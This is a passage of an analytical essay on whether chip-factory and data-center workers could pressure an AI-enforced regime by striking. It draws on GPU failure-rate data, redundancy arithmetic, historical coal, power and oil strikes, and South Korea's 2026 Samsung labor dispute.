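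A stoppage by the workers who run the chip factories or maintain their EUV machines would take longer than any other to reduce the regime's existing computing capacity, which would shrink only as installed chips failed.

### How many chips fail in a year

The best-known failure counts come from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common type of AI chip. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) recorded 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from faults in the GPUs' memory over 54 days. The total equals 1.34% of the number of chips, or about 9% a year at that rate. The data scientist David Bader also puts GPU failures at about 9% a year, against roughly 5% for ordinary processors, according to *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025).

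Newer data from Meta give a lower rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. The same two types of fault caused 30.3% of these interruptions. If each server held eight GPUs, those faults affected about 3% of GPUs a year. Titan, a supercomputer that ran for nearly seven years, had a similar rate. *SSH-Net* (Min, Wang and Chen, 2026) analyzes 4,220 first failures among Titan's 19,319 GPUs, or about 3.5% a year.

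These rates probably overstate how many chips a regime would lose, because many faults do not destroy the chip. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports ten faults with GPU error codes among 504 of Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs over 55 days, a rate of 13% a year. The standard response to each was to reset or restart something, which software can often do. At Blue Waters, nearly a third of GPU faults required a new GPU, but staff replaced only 123 of 4,228 GPUs in more than eight years, or less than 0.4% a year, though those were much older models.

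Other evidence points to higher losses. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported that 2–5% of the hardware in its AI clusters failed each month, and many faults needed repair by the vendor. Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis said in a March 2026 podcast that around 15% of newly installed Blackwell GPUs, the family that includes the B200, have to be removed, though some only need plugging back in. He considers the optical links between machines even less reliable. If most bad chips fail early, as Elon Musk argues, a regime would be most vulnerable to a work stoppage just after installing many new chips.

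### Seventeen years, or six months

Suppose a regime loses 9% of its working chips each year, cannot replace any, and needs a fifth of its original capacity for enforcement. After *n* years it has 0.91ⁿ of its chips left. Setting 0.91ⁿ = 0.2 gives *n* = ln 0.2 / ln 0.91, where ln is the natural logarithm, or about 17 years. The same calculation with other loss rates gives very different answers:

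| Share of chips lost | Source of the rate | Time until half remain | Time until a fifth remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | Salpekar and colleagues | 23 years | 53 years |
| 9% a year | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 7 years | 17 years |
| 2% a month | IBM, lower figure | 2.9 years | 6.6 years |
| 5% a month | IBM, upper figure | 1.1 years | 2.6 years |

The longest times calculated from a constant loss rate go far beyond the evidence, because that calculation ignores wear. The research group AI Impacts puts a GPU's life at five to seven years, and *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* includes an estimate of five to ten. A much shorter figure, "three years at most", has circulated widely. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traces it to an anonymous person in what was probably a paid interview, and notes that Google has reported running eight-year-old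 AI chips at full load. Even five years is much longer than the 18 months it takes to train an EUV engineer, so a regime with no serious rival could outlast a strike by chipmakers or field service engineers.

The chips could become unusable much sooner if a single chip failure put a whole machine out of use. If each machine has eight GPUs and 9% of GPUs fail each year, only a fifth of the machines would have all eight working after about two years. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because software may be able to use the remaining seven GPUs and faults tend to cluster in a few bad machines. In Lablup's cluster, 3 of the 63 servers accounted for more than half the occasions when operators kept a server out of a training job.

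A fault in shared power or cooling could stop the computing even sooner. Facility power problems shut down all of Blue Waters 15 times in eight years, or about once every six months. At that rate, a site would have a 15% chance of running for a year without a shutdown. If restarting it required someone on site, its chips would stop after about six months on average, even though most could have worked for years.

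Blue Waters' operators left out backup power to save money, so a well-built data center should be much more reliable. Weather caused ten of the shutdowns, and AI might restart a site remotely after a brief power cut. But shared systems also caused the biggest outages at Delta, a newer supercomputer at Illinois with 1,168 GPUs. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) lists eight system-wide outages there in about two and a half years. The causes included a tornado, network problems and file system errors, but no GPU errors.

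Poor cooling can also shorten the chips' lives without shutting anything down. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* reports that GPU reliability depended strongly on how well heat escaped. Goedecke writes that in the bottom section of Titan's cabinets, more than 90% of the GPUs nearest the cold air survived six years, compared with just over 60% of those farthest from it.

### Two years on the seabed

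Microsoft has tested how long servers last with nobody to repair them. In 2018, its Project Natick team sank a sealed steel cylinder full of servers off Scotland's Orkney Islands. According to DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more*, 6 of the 855 servers (0.7%) failed in just over 25 months, compared with 8 of 135 servers (5.9%) in an ordinary data center.

Microsoft's researchers thought servers in the cylinder failed less often mainly because it was filled with dry nitrogen, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and because no people were there to bump the equipment. If they are right, maintainers cause some of the faults they repair, and a walkout might reduce server failures at first. The team planned to take failed servers offline instead of repairing them, and to replace the whole set about every five years. A regime could build its data centers the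 same way and do without daily server repairs.

The test is weaker evidence about the rest of the system, because engineers monitored the cylinder from outside, people on land kept the local grid running, and cold seawater carried away the heat. The cylinder also held cloud servers from 2018. Patel puts a current rack of AI servers at 120 to 140 kilowatts, which requires much more intensive cooling. The exact ratio is also uncertain, because the comparison group had only eight failures. Microsoft has since ended the project. Noelle Walsh, who runs its data centers, said it worked but she was not building any more under the sea.

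### Preparing for a stoppage

In a post, AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone would doom itself, because it would still need the power grid, spare parts and new chips. A commenter objected that the argument overlooks obvious partial remedies. A regime that expected a strike would have several of these remedies.

A regime could stockpile spare parts, as Britain stockpiled coal before the miners' strike of 1984. But the parts would help only against a strike by the people who make them, since someone still has to install them. If the data center's own technicians walked out, the regime would need spare machines that were already installed and connected. Lablup's cluster had 3 spare servers for 60 in use. Cui and colleagues estimate that large systems need 5–20% extra capacity to absorb GPU failures, even with staff making repairs. A regime could install much more than that. At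 a loss of 9% a year, each doubling of its installed chips would add about seven years to how long it could run without repairs.

Extra power and cooling equipment would add less time. Backup equipment works so well today because maintainers repair the first failure before the second happens. Suppose a site has one cooling plant that breaks down at random, every two years on average. If the site adds a second plant that fails independently, and either can cool the site alone, both will be down at once only about once in 700 years, provided that someone fixes each breakdown within a day. If nobody fixes anything, the first breakdown will come after one year on average and the remaining plant will last two more, so adding the second plant extends the cooling from two years to three. Even ten such plants would last just under six years on average.

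This gives facility technicians more leverage than the chip figures suggest, but the regime could restore much of the protection with a few managers, soldiers or strikebreakers able to fix one pump at a time.

The regime could save chips and electricity by cutting off commercial users first and keeping its remaining machines for surveillance and policing. According to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), a company has reason to retire a working chip once powering and cooling it costs more than its output earns. A regime could instead run the chip until it broke.

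Patel says data centers use 3–4% of the electricity on the American grid and expects 10% by 2028. If enforcement needed a fifth of that computing, it would use at most 2% of the grid's power. A strike that shut down nine-tenths of the country's power stations could therefore leave more than enough for the regime, if engineers could keep the remaining grid stable and direct power to the data centers used for enforcement. Homes and hospitals would lose power long before the enforcement computers did, which could turn the public against the strikers.

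Data centers with their own power supply would be easier to protect. Patel expects about half of the capacity added near the end of the decade to generate power on site, using anything from ship engines to solar panels with batteries. A site with its own turbines would depend on a small crew. Solar panels and batteries would need less daily attention, but they would eventually need repair.

### When a rival keeps building

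All these measures help a regime keep the computing it has. That might not be enough if a hostile power were adding more, because the regime would fall behind even if all its chips kept working. Patel expects the AI capacity that the world adds each year to rise from about 20 gigawatts in 2026 to 200 in 2030. If a regime had 20 gigawatts when its chip supply stopped and lost 9% a year, it would have about 14 left after four years. By then, a rival that bought only a tenth of the world's new chips would be adding 20 gigawatts a year.

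The regime might also need to train new models to keep up, and hardware faults disrupt training more than they would disrupt enforcement. A system that scans camera footage can spread the work over many separate machines, but a training job may need thousands of chips to work in step, so one fault can halt them all. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, warn that operators could not run large jobs effectively without a way to take faulty machines out of service. Software can do this, but fewer and fewer machines will be left if nobody repairs the faulty ones. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes when training on 100,000 GPUs. Their new training method lets most of the machines keep working after a failure, which raises the share of time spent on useful training from 44% to 80%.

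A regime with a rival would also give up more by stockpiling chips. Kandek (2026), in notes on Patel's interview, describes a memory shortage that will last several years, partly because new memory fabs take about two years to build. The regime could not use stored chips against its rival now, and newer chips would soon outperform them. A regime in a close race would probably hold few spare chips, so a fab strike could start to hurt it within months.

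## When coal, power and oil strikes forced governments to yield, and when they failed

Since the 1970s, strikes by coal miners, oil workers and power station staff have forced several governments to yield, while other governments have sat out strikes that looked just as dangerous. Each government depended on a particular group of workers for its energy, much as an AI-enforced regime would depend on the workers who run its chip factories and data centers. However, none of these governments used AI to enforce its rules.

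### British miners in 1972 and 1974

In December 1970, British power station workers banned overtime and began a work-to-rule, slowing production by following every rule to the letter. This caused rolling blackouts across the country, according to the University of Glasgow's *Energy in History*. Britain relied overwhelmingly on coal-fired power stations, so miners could also cut off its electricity, though more slowly.

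British coal miners forced the government to yield in early 1972. Their pay had fallen behind that of other industrial workers since 1960, and their union wanted a large rise. About 280,000 miners stopped work on 9 January. Many commentators thought they could not win, partly because the power stations held weeks of coal. But the miners sent pickets to power stations, ports and fuel depots, and many train and lorry drivers refused to pass them. At the Saltley depot in Birmingham, pickets spent a week trying to stop lorries from collecting coke, a fuel made from coal. On 10 February, thousands of local factory workers joined them and the police had the gates closed.

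The government had declared a state of emergency the day before. Long power cuts began about a month into the strike, and employers sent more than a million other workers home. An official inquiry then recommended pay rises of roughly 15% to 30%, depending on the job, and the miners returned to work on 28 February. The coal stocks were much less useful to the government than they looked, because many of the people who moved the coal sided with the miners. A regime with a warehouse full of spare parts would have the same problem if the people who delivered and installed them supported a strike.

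The miners banned overtime again in November 1973 over another pay claim. Arab oil producers had just cut their exports, so the government could not easily replace coal with oil. It limited most businesses to three days of electricity a week from January 1974. About 260,000 miners began a full strike in February, after 81% voted for one. The prime minister, Edward Heath, called an election over who governed Britain and lost his majority. The new Labour government settled with the miners within days. The miners created the crisis, but voters removed Heath, and an AI-enforced regime would be unlikely to give voters that chance.

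### Fourteen days in Northern Ireland

Events in Britain encouraged a small group of Protestant workers in Northern Ireland to use electricity as a political weapon, according to *Fourteen May Days* (Anderson, 1994). The Ulster Workers' Council wanted to bring down the Executive, the region's new government, in which unionists, who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, shared power with nationalists, who wanted a united Ireland. The council also opposed the Sunningdale Agreement, which would have given the Republic of Ireland a say in how the region was run.

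The Ulster Workers' Council strike began on 15 May 1974, and almost everyone went to work that morning. But by lunchtime, the council's supporters in the power stations had cut electricity output to 60% of normal. The Irish News' *Authorities fatally underestimated strength of Ulster Workers' Council strike* names five large employers whose factories had closed by then because they had no power. Protestant paramilitaries blocked roads and threatened people who kept working. There is no good count of the strikers, and Anderson argues that workers who went home because they were frightened or had no electricity were locked out, not on strike.

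By 20 May, electricity output had stabilized at about 40% of normal, according to the Department of Commerce's official review, *May 1974 UWC Strike* (1974). Melaugh, in *Ulster Workers' Council Strike*, puts it at about a third. The strike's leaders had said this would be enough for homes and farms if industry shut down, but the electricity service could not supply only the customers the strikers wanted to spare. In areas outside Belfast, the blackouts lasted longer than the periods with power, and by the end of the strike, water and sewage pumping was critically short of standby generators. Maintainers might find it equally hard to stop a regime's computers without harming hospitals.

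The government's emergency plan was for soldiers to take over the unskilled and semi-skilled jobs in the power stations while the middle managers, who had the technical knowledge, stayed at work. The army had the troops ready at 48 hours' notice instead of the planned seven days. But when the public began to discuss the idea, middle managers at the Belfast station and at Ballylumford, which was producing most of the remaining electricity, signed a declaration that they would stop work if the troops moved in. The head of the electricity service advised that soldiers and senior managers could not keep the system running alone, and the government never sent the troops in.

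After the strike, the army looked into training soldiers for every vital job in the electricity system. It tentatively concluded that this would take at least two years and might still not be enough. In the terms used earlier, *R* was at least 24 months, while *H* was a matter of days.

The army took over an oil refinery and 21 petrol stations on 27 May. The Department of Commerce lists the problems that followed. Refinery workers arrived for the six o'clock shift, found soldiers there and left. Nobody could pump fuel into the tankers until late afternoon, because the standby generator was hard to operate. Civil servants who had volunteered to run the petrol stations later said they would have liked more instruction on the pump meters and on measuring the fuel in the tanks. The strike's leaders responded to the takeover by calling on people to stop helping with essential services and announcing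 that Ballylumford would close at midnight.

The next day, Brian Faulkner, the head of the Executive, resigned with his unionist colleagues after the British government again refused to meet the strikers. The Executive collapsed, and London took over governing the region.

This is the strongest historical case for the maintainers' leverage, since the workers' skills defeated a government that had an army and a plan. But the strikers had other advantages. The official review called the security forces "inactive or ineffective", and at first those forces did not try to clear the roadblocks. The strike had substantial support in Protestant areas, and by its end many Protestants blamed the Executive for the damage. London could also let the Executive fall without giving up its own authority, which made conceding much easier. The strikers used their leverage to destroy a power-sharing arrangement,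 so workers who can check a government will not necessarily make it more democratic.

### The same power station three years later

In May 1977, some of the same people tried again, in a strike led by the politician Ian Paisley. They wanted tougher action against the Irish Republican Army (IRA) and the return of a regional parliament run by the Protestant majority. According to Moloney and Pollak's *Paisley* (1986), the organizers expected electricity output to fall to 30% of normal within three days. Billy Kelly, who had won over the Ballylumford power workers in 1974, had assured them of the station's support, but he had barely consulted the workers there.

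Ballylumford's 450 workers then produced two-thirds of Northern Ireland's electricity. On the third day of the strike, a delegation from the station met Roy Mason, the British minister in charge of the region. He gave them a signed statement promising more police, better police equipment and more undercover army operations, measures he had been working on before the strike. The next day, the workers voted by nearly three to two against joining the strike. When Paisley pleaded with them, they told him that they would supply either full power or none, and that a total shutdown would kill people in hospitals and old people's homes. He backed down, and the organizers called off the strike a few days later.

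Mason took a firmer line than the government had in 1974. He flew in 1,200 extra troops, and the police removed more than 700 roadblocks. But he still could not have replaced the power workers. The Northern Ireland Office's *Lessons from the Strike* (1977) estimated that the military plan could supply little more than half of normal spring demand, and that the soldiers could not run the stations at all without senior managers. Power workers had also made clear that they would not work alongside the troops, so officials kept the soldiers well away from the stations.

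The government depended on Ballylumford as much as before and had made little progress in replacing the staff. It won because the organizers never had the power workers' support and because it gave those workers something they wanted. A regime could likewise give its maintainers something they want, and it would not need robots to replace them.

### Iranian oil and Soviet coal

In Iran, an oil strike helped bring down a dictatorship. Mass protests against the Shah had been growing for months when oil workers began to walk out in September 1978. They first demanded better pay and housing, but by late October they also wanted an end to martial law and the release of political prisoners. Roughly 37,000 workers took part, and within weeks output fell from nearly 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million, which deprived the state of most of its income.

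The Shah appointed a military government in November. It sent soldiers into the oil fields, arrested strike leaders and threatened to dismiss workers and evict them from company housing. Much of the output returned, but the workers struck again in December, and by the end of the month Iran was producing less oil than it used at home. Exports stopped and motorists queued for hours. The soldiers occupying the pumps and refineries could not run them at anything like normal capacity.

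The oil workers were part of a much wider stoppage that included banks, customs offices and government departments. Electricity workers blacked out Tehran during state television's evening news. The Shah left in January 1979. On 9 February, the technicians who maintained the air force's planes mutinied, which started the final fighting. The Shah's last government fell two days later, after the army's commanders declared themselves neutral.

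Soviet miners won their first strike much faster. It began in the Siberian town of Mezhdurechensk on 10 July 1989, over pay, poor food supplies and a shortage of soap. Within two weeks, around 400,000 miners from Siberia to Ukraine had joined. Before the lost coal had caused serious shortages, Mikhail Gorbachev's government promised higher pay, more consumer goods and more independence for the mines. It feared what would happen if the strikes spread to the railways or continued into the winter.

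By March 1991 the Soviet government had kept few of those promises, and up to 300,000 miners went on strike again. This time many demanded Gorbachev's resignation. About two-thirds of the mines kept working, which gave the government some protection, but steelworks soon ran short of coal. The strike lasted two months and ended with large pay rises and an agreement to transfer mines in Russia from the Soviet government to the Russian republic, led by Gorbachev's rival Boris Yeltsin. Gorbachev stayed in office until the Soviet Union broke up that December. The miners had weakened him, but so had nationalist movements, a collapsing economy and an attempted coup, so nobody can say how much the miners contributed to his fall.

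### How Britain prepared for 1984

The British Conservatives studied their defeats by the miners. A party report from the late 1970s, known as the Ridley Plan after the politician Nicholas Ridley, set out how a future government could win. Its main proposals correspond closely to the four conditions of leverage:

- Power stations should be able to burn oil as well as coal, which would reduce the country's dependence on miners.
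- Haulage firms should recruit non-union drivers to move coal, so that the government could replace drivers who supported a strike.
- The government should build up coal stocks and cut off state benefits to strikers, so that it could hold out longer than they could.
- A large, mobile police force should deal with pickets, which would make it harder for strikers to act together.

Margaret Thatcher's government was not ready for a strike when miners threatened one in February 1981, so it withdrew its plan to close pits and began building up coal stocks. By March 1984, Britain had stored roughly 50 million tonnes, nearly half a year's consumption.

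In March 1984, Britain's state coal company announced that it would close about 20 pits, with the loss of some 20,000 jobs. At the height of the strike that followed, around 142,000 miners were out. But the union had not held a national vote, and most miners in Nottinghamshire kept working. Power stations burned far more oil than usual, lorries carried coal past the pickets, and Britain went through the whole winter without power cuts. The police made 11,291 arrests. On 3 March 1985, after almost a year, the union's delegates voted to end the strike without an agreement.

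The government nearly lost its protection once. In September 1984, the union of pit deputies, the supervisors responsible for safety underground, voted by more than four to one to strike. By law, no pit could operate without deputies, so a walkout by about 16,000 supervisors would have closed the Nottinghamshire mines too, which 142,000 miners had been unable to do. In October, before the strike began, the union called it off in return for a change in the coal company's procedure for future closures, which saved few pits.

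The dispute cost the state billions of pounds, far more than keeping the threatened pits open for another year would have. Nigel Lawson, the finance minister, told Parliament during the strike that the money was a worthwhile investment. The government was paying to avoid future defeats as well as this one. A regime that thought this way would consider *C*, the cost of conceding, to be high even if its maintainers asked for very little.

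The government's retreat in 1981 gave it three more years to prepare, and that preparation reversed the result. An AI-enforced regime could likewise grant a small demand now and use the time to install spare machines or improve its robots.

### Venezuela and Myanmar

The strike at PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company, did far more damage than the British miners' strike of 1984, but it still failed. It began on 2 December 2002 as part of a general strike by business groups, unions and opposition parties, who wanted President Hugo Chávez to resign or hold early elections. About half of the company's roughly 40,000 employees took part, including many managers and engineers. Tanker captains refused to move their ships. Within weeks, oil output fell from about 3 million barrels a day to a few hundred thousand, and long queues formed at petrol stations.

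INTESA, a contractor partly owned by the American company SAIC, ran nearly all of PDVSA's information systems, and most INTESA employees also joined the strike. Without them, the remaining workers could not use systems they needed to load ships, run refineries and pay bills. They operated some equipment by hand while technicians from elsewhere worked to regain control of the computers. The government accused INTESA of sabotage, which the company denied.

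Chávez restarted production with soldiers, loyal employees, retired staff and foreign crews, and imported petrol from countries including Brazil. The strike collapsed in early February 2003, and the government dismissed more than 18,000 PDVSA employees. The economy had shrunk to about three-quarters of its size in the same months a year earlier. Chávez stayed in power and won a national vote on his presidency in 2004.

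The dismissals hurt the company for much longer. Output recovered to about 2.5 million barrels a day during 2003, but by most outside estimates it never returned to its pre-strike level. Many of the dismissed engineers left to work abroad, including in Colombia, whose own oil output later rose sharply. By 2020, Venezuela was producing well under a million barrels a day, though underinvestment, corruption and American sanctions also contributed to the decline. Still, even poor replacements for a skilled workforce can be enough to get a ruler through the next few months. An AI-enforced regime might accept a similar loss of computing power if it kept enough for the police.

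In Myanmar, thousands of electricity workers joined a civil disobedience movement to restore the elected government after the army seized power on 1 February 2021. Some left their posts, while others refused to read meters or collect payments. Many customers stopped paying their bills. The army dismissed strikers, evicted them from government housing and arrested some of them. Soldiers accompanied bill collectors and cut off customers who would not pay.

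The strike cost Myanmar's army a great deal of revenue, but most of the electricity system kept running in the first year. About half of the country's power came from dams, which need few operators, and enough staff stayed at work or returned. Severe blackouts came later, mainly because of fuel shortages, war damage and abandoned investment. They hurt the army's opponents as much as the army, which had its own generators and remained in power.

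### The strikes compared

In this table, "strong" means that a condition favored the workers.

| Strike | Dependence | Irreplaceability | Endurance | Coordination | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British miners, 1972 | Strong: most electricity came from coal | Strong: drivers would not move the stocks | Strong: power cuts after a month | Strong: all coalfields, with help from other unions | Large pay rise |
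| British miners, 1974 | Strong: oil was scarce too | Strong | Strong: three-day week before the full strike | Strong: 81% voted to strike | Government lost an election; miners won a rise |
| Northern Ireland, 1974 | Strong: power cuts on the first day | Strong: at least two years to train soldiers | Strong: near-total blackout in two weeks | Mixed: committed power workers, but much intimidation elsewhere | Executive fell |
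| Northern Ireland, 1977 | Strong | Strong: soldiers could supply about half | Untested | Weak: power workers voted against joining | Strike called off |
| Iran, 1978–79 | Strong: oil funded the state | Strong: soldiers could not run the industry | Strong: fuel shortages within about three months | Strong: part of a general strike | Monarchy fell after the army stepped aside |
| Soviet miners, 1989 | Strong | Strong | Untested: government settled in days | Strong: spread across the country | Many promises, few of them kept |
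| Soviet miners, 1991 | Mixed: most mines still worked | Strong | Mixed: steelworks short of coal | Mixed: about a third of mines | Pay rises and transfer of mines |
| British miners, 1984–85 | Weak: oil and working pits filled the gap | Mixed: new drivers, but no new miners | Weak: no power cuts in a year | Weak: no national vote; many kept working | Defeat |
| Venezuela, 2002–03 | Strong: output fell by about 90% | Mixed: poor substitutes within weeks | Weak: government held out | Mixed: about half of staff | Defeat and mass dismissals |
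| Myanmar, from 2021 | Strong | Mixed: enough staff remained | Weak: army accepted the losses | Mixed: thousands, but not all | Army stayed in power |

The workers did well when all four conditions were strong and badly when two or more were weak or mixed, with the partial exception of the Soviet strike of 1991. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is easier to call a condition strong when the result is already known. The government's endurance is the hardest condition to judge in advance. In December 2002, with oil output down by nine-tenths, many Venezuelans expected Chávez to fall, but he outlasted the strike.

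The size of the demand explains some outcomes that the four conditions don't. Heath in 1972 and Gorbachev in 1989 could meet the miners' demands and stay in office. Chávez and Myanmar's generals would have had to give up power, so they had reason to accept almost any economic loss. The Shah never conceded either. He fell because he could no longer make people obey. Northern Ireland's strikers brought down a government without a mutiny, but it was a regional one that London could do without.

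### What the statistics add

These strikes are well known, and strikes that fail within a day or two rarely become so. Melaugh notes that loyalist groups, from the hard-line wing of unionism, tried political stoppages before and after 1974, and that most failed or achieved little. Studies of large numbers of campaigns can partly correct for this bias toward well-known cases.

In *Who Revolts?* (2019), Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig collected data on movements against governments around the world from 1900 to 2006. They recorded which social group dominated each movement, such as industrial workers, the urban middle classes, peasants or a religious group. Democracy followed more often when industrial workers dominated a movement than when other groups did, or when a country had no organized mass opposition. The result for workers held up strongly when the researchers changed their methods and allowed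 for other explanations, but the result for the middle classes was mixed.

*We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (2019), the researchers' summary for general readers, suggests two reasons for the difference: industrial workers often want democracy, and they can press for it through unions, international labor networks and social democratic parties. Peasants' movements rarely led to democracy, perhaps because peasants lacked either the power or the motive. The link between industrial workers' movements and democracy was stronger in urban societies and in more recent decades.

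*Striking it Free?* (2017), by Butcher, Gray and Mitchell, looks at organization instead of class, testing whether civil resistance campaigns do better when national trade unions take part. Union participation made success more likely in the short term, made failure less likely and improved the chances of democracy afterwards. The number of participants was linked only to short-term success. The paper argues that unions bring leverage because the state partly depends on the people in their networks, and resilience because they combine strong local ties with a national structure. The finding about numbers is mildly encouraging for maintainers, who could never form a large movement, but they would need an organization that reaches beyond their own workplaces.

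A pattern can be robust and still be misleading about its cause. Workers may be more likely to join movements that are already likely to win. Suppose 50 movements challenge weak governments and 50 challenge strong ones. Movements beat weak governments 80% of the time and strong ones 20% of the time, whether or not workers take part. If workers join 40 of the movements against weak governments but only 10 of those against strong ones, movements with workers will win 34 times out of 50 (68%), and those without will win 16 times out of 50 (32%). Workers will seem to have more than doubled the chance of success, even though their participation made no difference.

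Egypt in 2011 shows how strikes can spread when a government already looks weak. Large strikes spread in the last few days before President Hosni Mubarak resigned, after two weeks of protests that the army had declined to crush. *Who Revolt?*, an earlier version of the study by Dahlum and colleagues, covers the years to 2012 and tests whether its finding about workers holds up after accounting for the possibility that the conditions that produce a campaign also affect its outcome. It does. Such tests can reduce the problem but can't remove it, because nobody can measure exactly how weak a government looked to workers on the day they decided to strike.

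The order of events in individual strikes helps a little in judging whether the workers forced the government to yield or joined a side that was already winning. Northern Ireland's power workers cut the electricity on the first morning, when almost everyone else had gone to work and even sympathetic politicians expected the strike to fail, so they were clearly not joining a winning side. Iran's oil workers went on strike after months of huge demonstrations, so their effect is harder to separate from everyone else's. Venezuela's oil workers joined a movement that lost.

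The studies also do not measure the power of maintainers specifically, because a movement dominated by industrial workers may include hundreds of thousands of people from many industries, who can fill the streets as well as stop production. Older data cannot show whether the same methods still work. *Pillars of Protest*, from the Norwegian development agency Norad, reports that mass campaigns for democracy have become more common but that their success rate has started to decline.

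### Who else had to refuse

The strikes that brought down governments had help from people outside the workplace. In Iran, conscripts deserted, technicians mutinied and the generals withdrew their support. In Northern Ireland, the police and army did little about the roadblocks at first, and the Executive ended when its unionist ministers resigned. Yeltsin, a powerful politician with his own government, backed the Soviet miners in 1991.

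Strikers who wanted a ruler to go failed where the armed forces stayed loyal. Chávez had survived a military coup in April 2002 and removed many disloyal officers before the oil strike began. During the strike, soldiers seized tankers and guarded replacement workers. In Myanmar, some soldiers and police deserted, but no major army unit changed sides.

An AI-enforced regime would have few or no soldiers who could desert, so maintainers who demanded its end would be in a position more like that of Venezuela's oil workers than Iran's. They might do better with a limited demand.

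British miners in 1972 and Soviet miners in 1989 won limited demands without any mutiny. But Heath's government accepted legal limits on what it could do to strikers, and Gorbachev chose not to use force. Other rulers have shot strikers, as the German occupiers of Europe did in the Second World War. The two miners' strikes are therefore weak evidence that the workers who run chip factories and data centers could win concessions from a regime whose enforcers would carry out any order.

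AI enforcement would not remove every kind of defection. The refusal that mattered most in Northern Ireland came from middle managers in the power stations. They had not started the strike, and many people in such jobs opposed it at first, but they would not work with soldiers. A regime that still needed engineers to supervise new recruits or robots could face the same refusal. It would have to find out in advance which engineers would stay, and the British government misjudged this twice. In 1974, its plan assumed that the middle managers would cooperate, but they refused. In 1977, it expected the Ballylumford workers to walk out, but they stayed.

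Maintainers may also have more leverage than the older strikes suggest. Chávez's soldiers could still carry out orders when the oil company's computers failed, and the Shah's army could still patrol Tehran during a blackout. An AI-enforced regime would lose some of its power to punish strikers if its data centers went dark. But the maintainers would have to shut down the computers used for enforcement, which the regime would protect first.

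## What chip workers won by threatening to strike at Samsung in 2026

In May 2026, workers at Samsung Electronics, the world's largest maker of memory chips, threatened to strike for 18 days. Without going on strike, they won bonuses expected to average more than $350,000 per worker in the memory business. Many of them make a part that AI servers need, unlike the miners and power workers in earlier disputes.

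### A shortage and a one-night test

A worldwide shortage of memory chips put the workers in a strong position. Samsung's operating profit for the first quarter rose nearly eightfold to a record, according to Fortune (2026). The company accounts for nearly a quarter of South Korea's exports, so a long stoppage would have hurt the country's economy. The unions wanted Samsung to remove the cap on bonuses and tie them to operating profit. Samsung's main rival, SK Hynix, had agreed in 2025 to put 10% of its operating profit into staff bonuses.

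The workers had organized only recently. Samsung kept unions out for most of its history, and its first strike, in July 2024, ended within a month without a pay deal. The company said the strike did not disrupt production. But the Trans-Company Union grew from about 6,300 members in September 2025 to 76,000 in April 2026, according to Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026). It was the first union to represent a majority of Samsung's South Korean staff.

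On April 23, about 40,000 workers rallied at the Pyeongtaek chip complex, south of Seoul, and many skipped the night shift that followed. The union said output on that shift fell by 58% in the foundry business, which makes chips that other companies design, and by 18% in memory, according to Reuters' *Samsung's chip output drops overnight as workers protest over pay, union says* (2026). These figures measure wafers moving through the fab, not finished chips, according to TrendForce. The shift lasted eight hours, so if every shift normally handles the same volume, the fabs lost about 19% of a day's foundry work and 6% of a day's memory work, and they could have made up some of it later.

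Wccftech's *Samsung Braces For Unprecedented Chaos After Union Rally* contrasts Samsung's highly mechanized memory fabs with its more labor-intensive foundry lines. If that explains the difference, the walkout had the least immediate effect on the chips in shortest supply. But a one-night walkout is a poor guide to an 18-day strike, because a fab can run for a shift with few repairs while faults build up. Samsung thought a full strike could shut its fabs completely, according to Fortune. Analysts cited by TrendForce expected disruption of 3–4% for DRAM, the main type of working memory, and 2–3% for the NAND chips used for storage.

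### What the court left of the strike

The government's National Labor Relations Commission tried to mediate, but a 17-hour session on May 13 failed. The unions planned for more than 45,000 workers to strike from May 21 to June 7.

On May 18, the Suwon District Court granted most of an injunction that Samsung had requested, but it did not ban the strike. Financial News' *Court partially grants Samsung Electronics injunction to block strike* (2026) reports that safety work and work to prevent damage to equipment and wafers had to continue with the usual staffing, hours and care. The court also barred the largest union from occupying facilities or locking other workers out. Each of the two unions would owe 100 million won (roughly $70,000) for every day it broke the order, and union leaders would owe 10 million won a day.

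Samsung had told the court that it needed at least 7,000 people for this work, or about one in 18 of its employees in South Korea. The judges gave no number but referred to usual staffing on "weekdays or weekends and holidays". The union's lawyers argued that weekend staffing would therefore be enough, and that the ruling left the union a substantial right to strike. Another lawyer, Yang Tae-jeong, thought it effectively banned industrial action, given how chip factories work, according to Financial News' *"Maintain Normal Staffing," Court Rules, but Union Vows to Push Ahead* (2026). The strike never began, so the disagreement was not resolved.

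The court's order matters for the argument about maintainers because it covered the workers most like them. It told the unions to keep staff working on ventilation, drainage and fire protection. These workers had the most power to hurt Samsung, because a stoppage by them could have quickly ruined wafers and equipment. The fines were small. The Trans-Company Union's daily penalty, shared among its members, would have come to about a dollar each.

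The government also had a stronger power: South Korea's labor minister can order emergency arbitration when a strike threatens serious harm to the economy or daily life. The order bans industrial action for 30 days, longer than the planned strike, while the commission mediates and arbitrates. Prime Minister Kim Min-seok raised the possibility of such an order on May 17. Governments had used the power four times before, between 4 and 60 days after a strike began. Lawyers disagreed about whether a minister could use it before a strike started.

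President Lee Jae Myung is a former rights lawyer, and observers regard his government as friendly to unions. But on the day of the ruling he wrote that management rights deserved as much respect as labor rights, according to Reuters' *Samsung Electronics, union hold last-ditch talks to avert strike* (2026).

### The settlement and the vote

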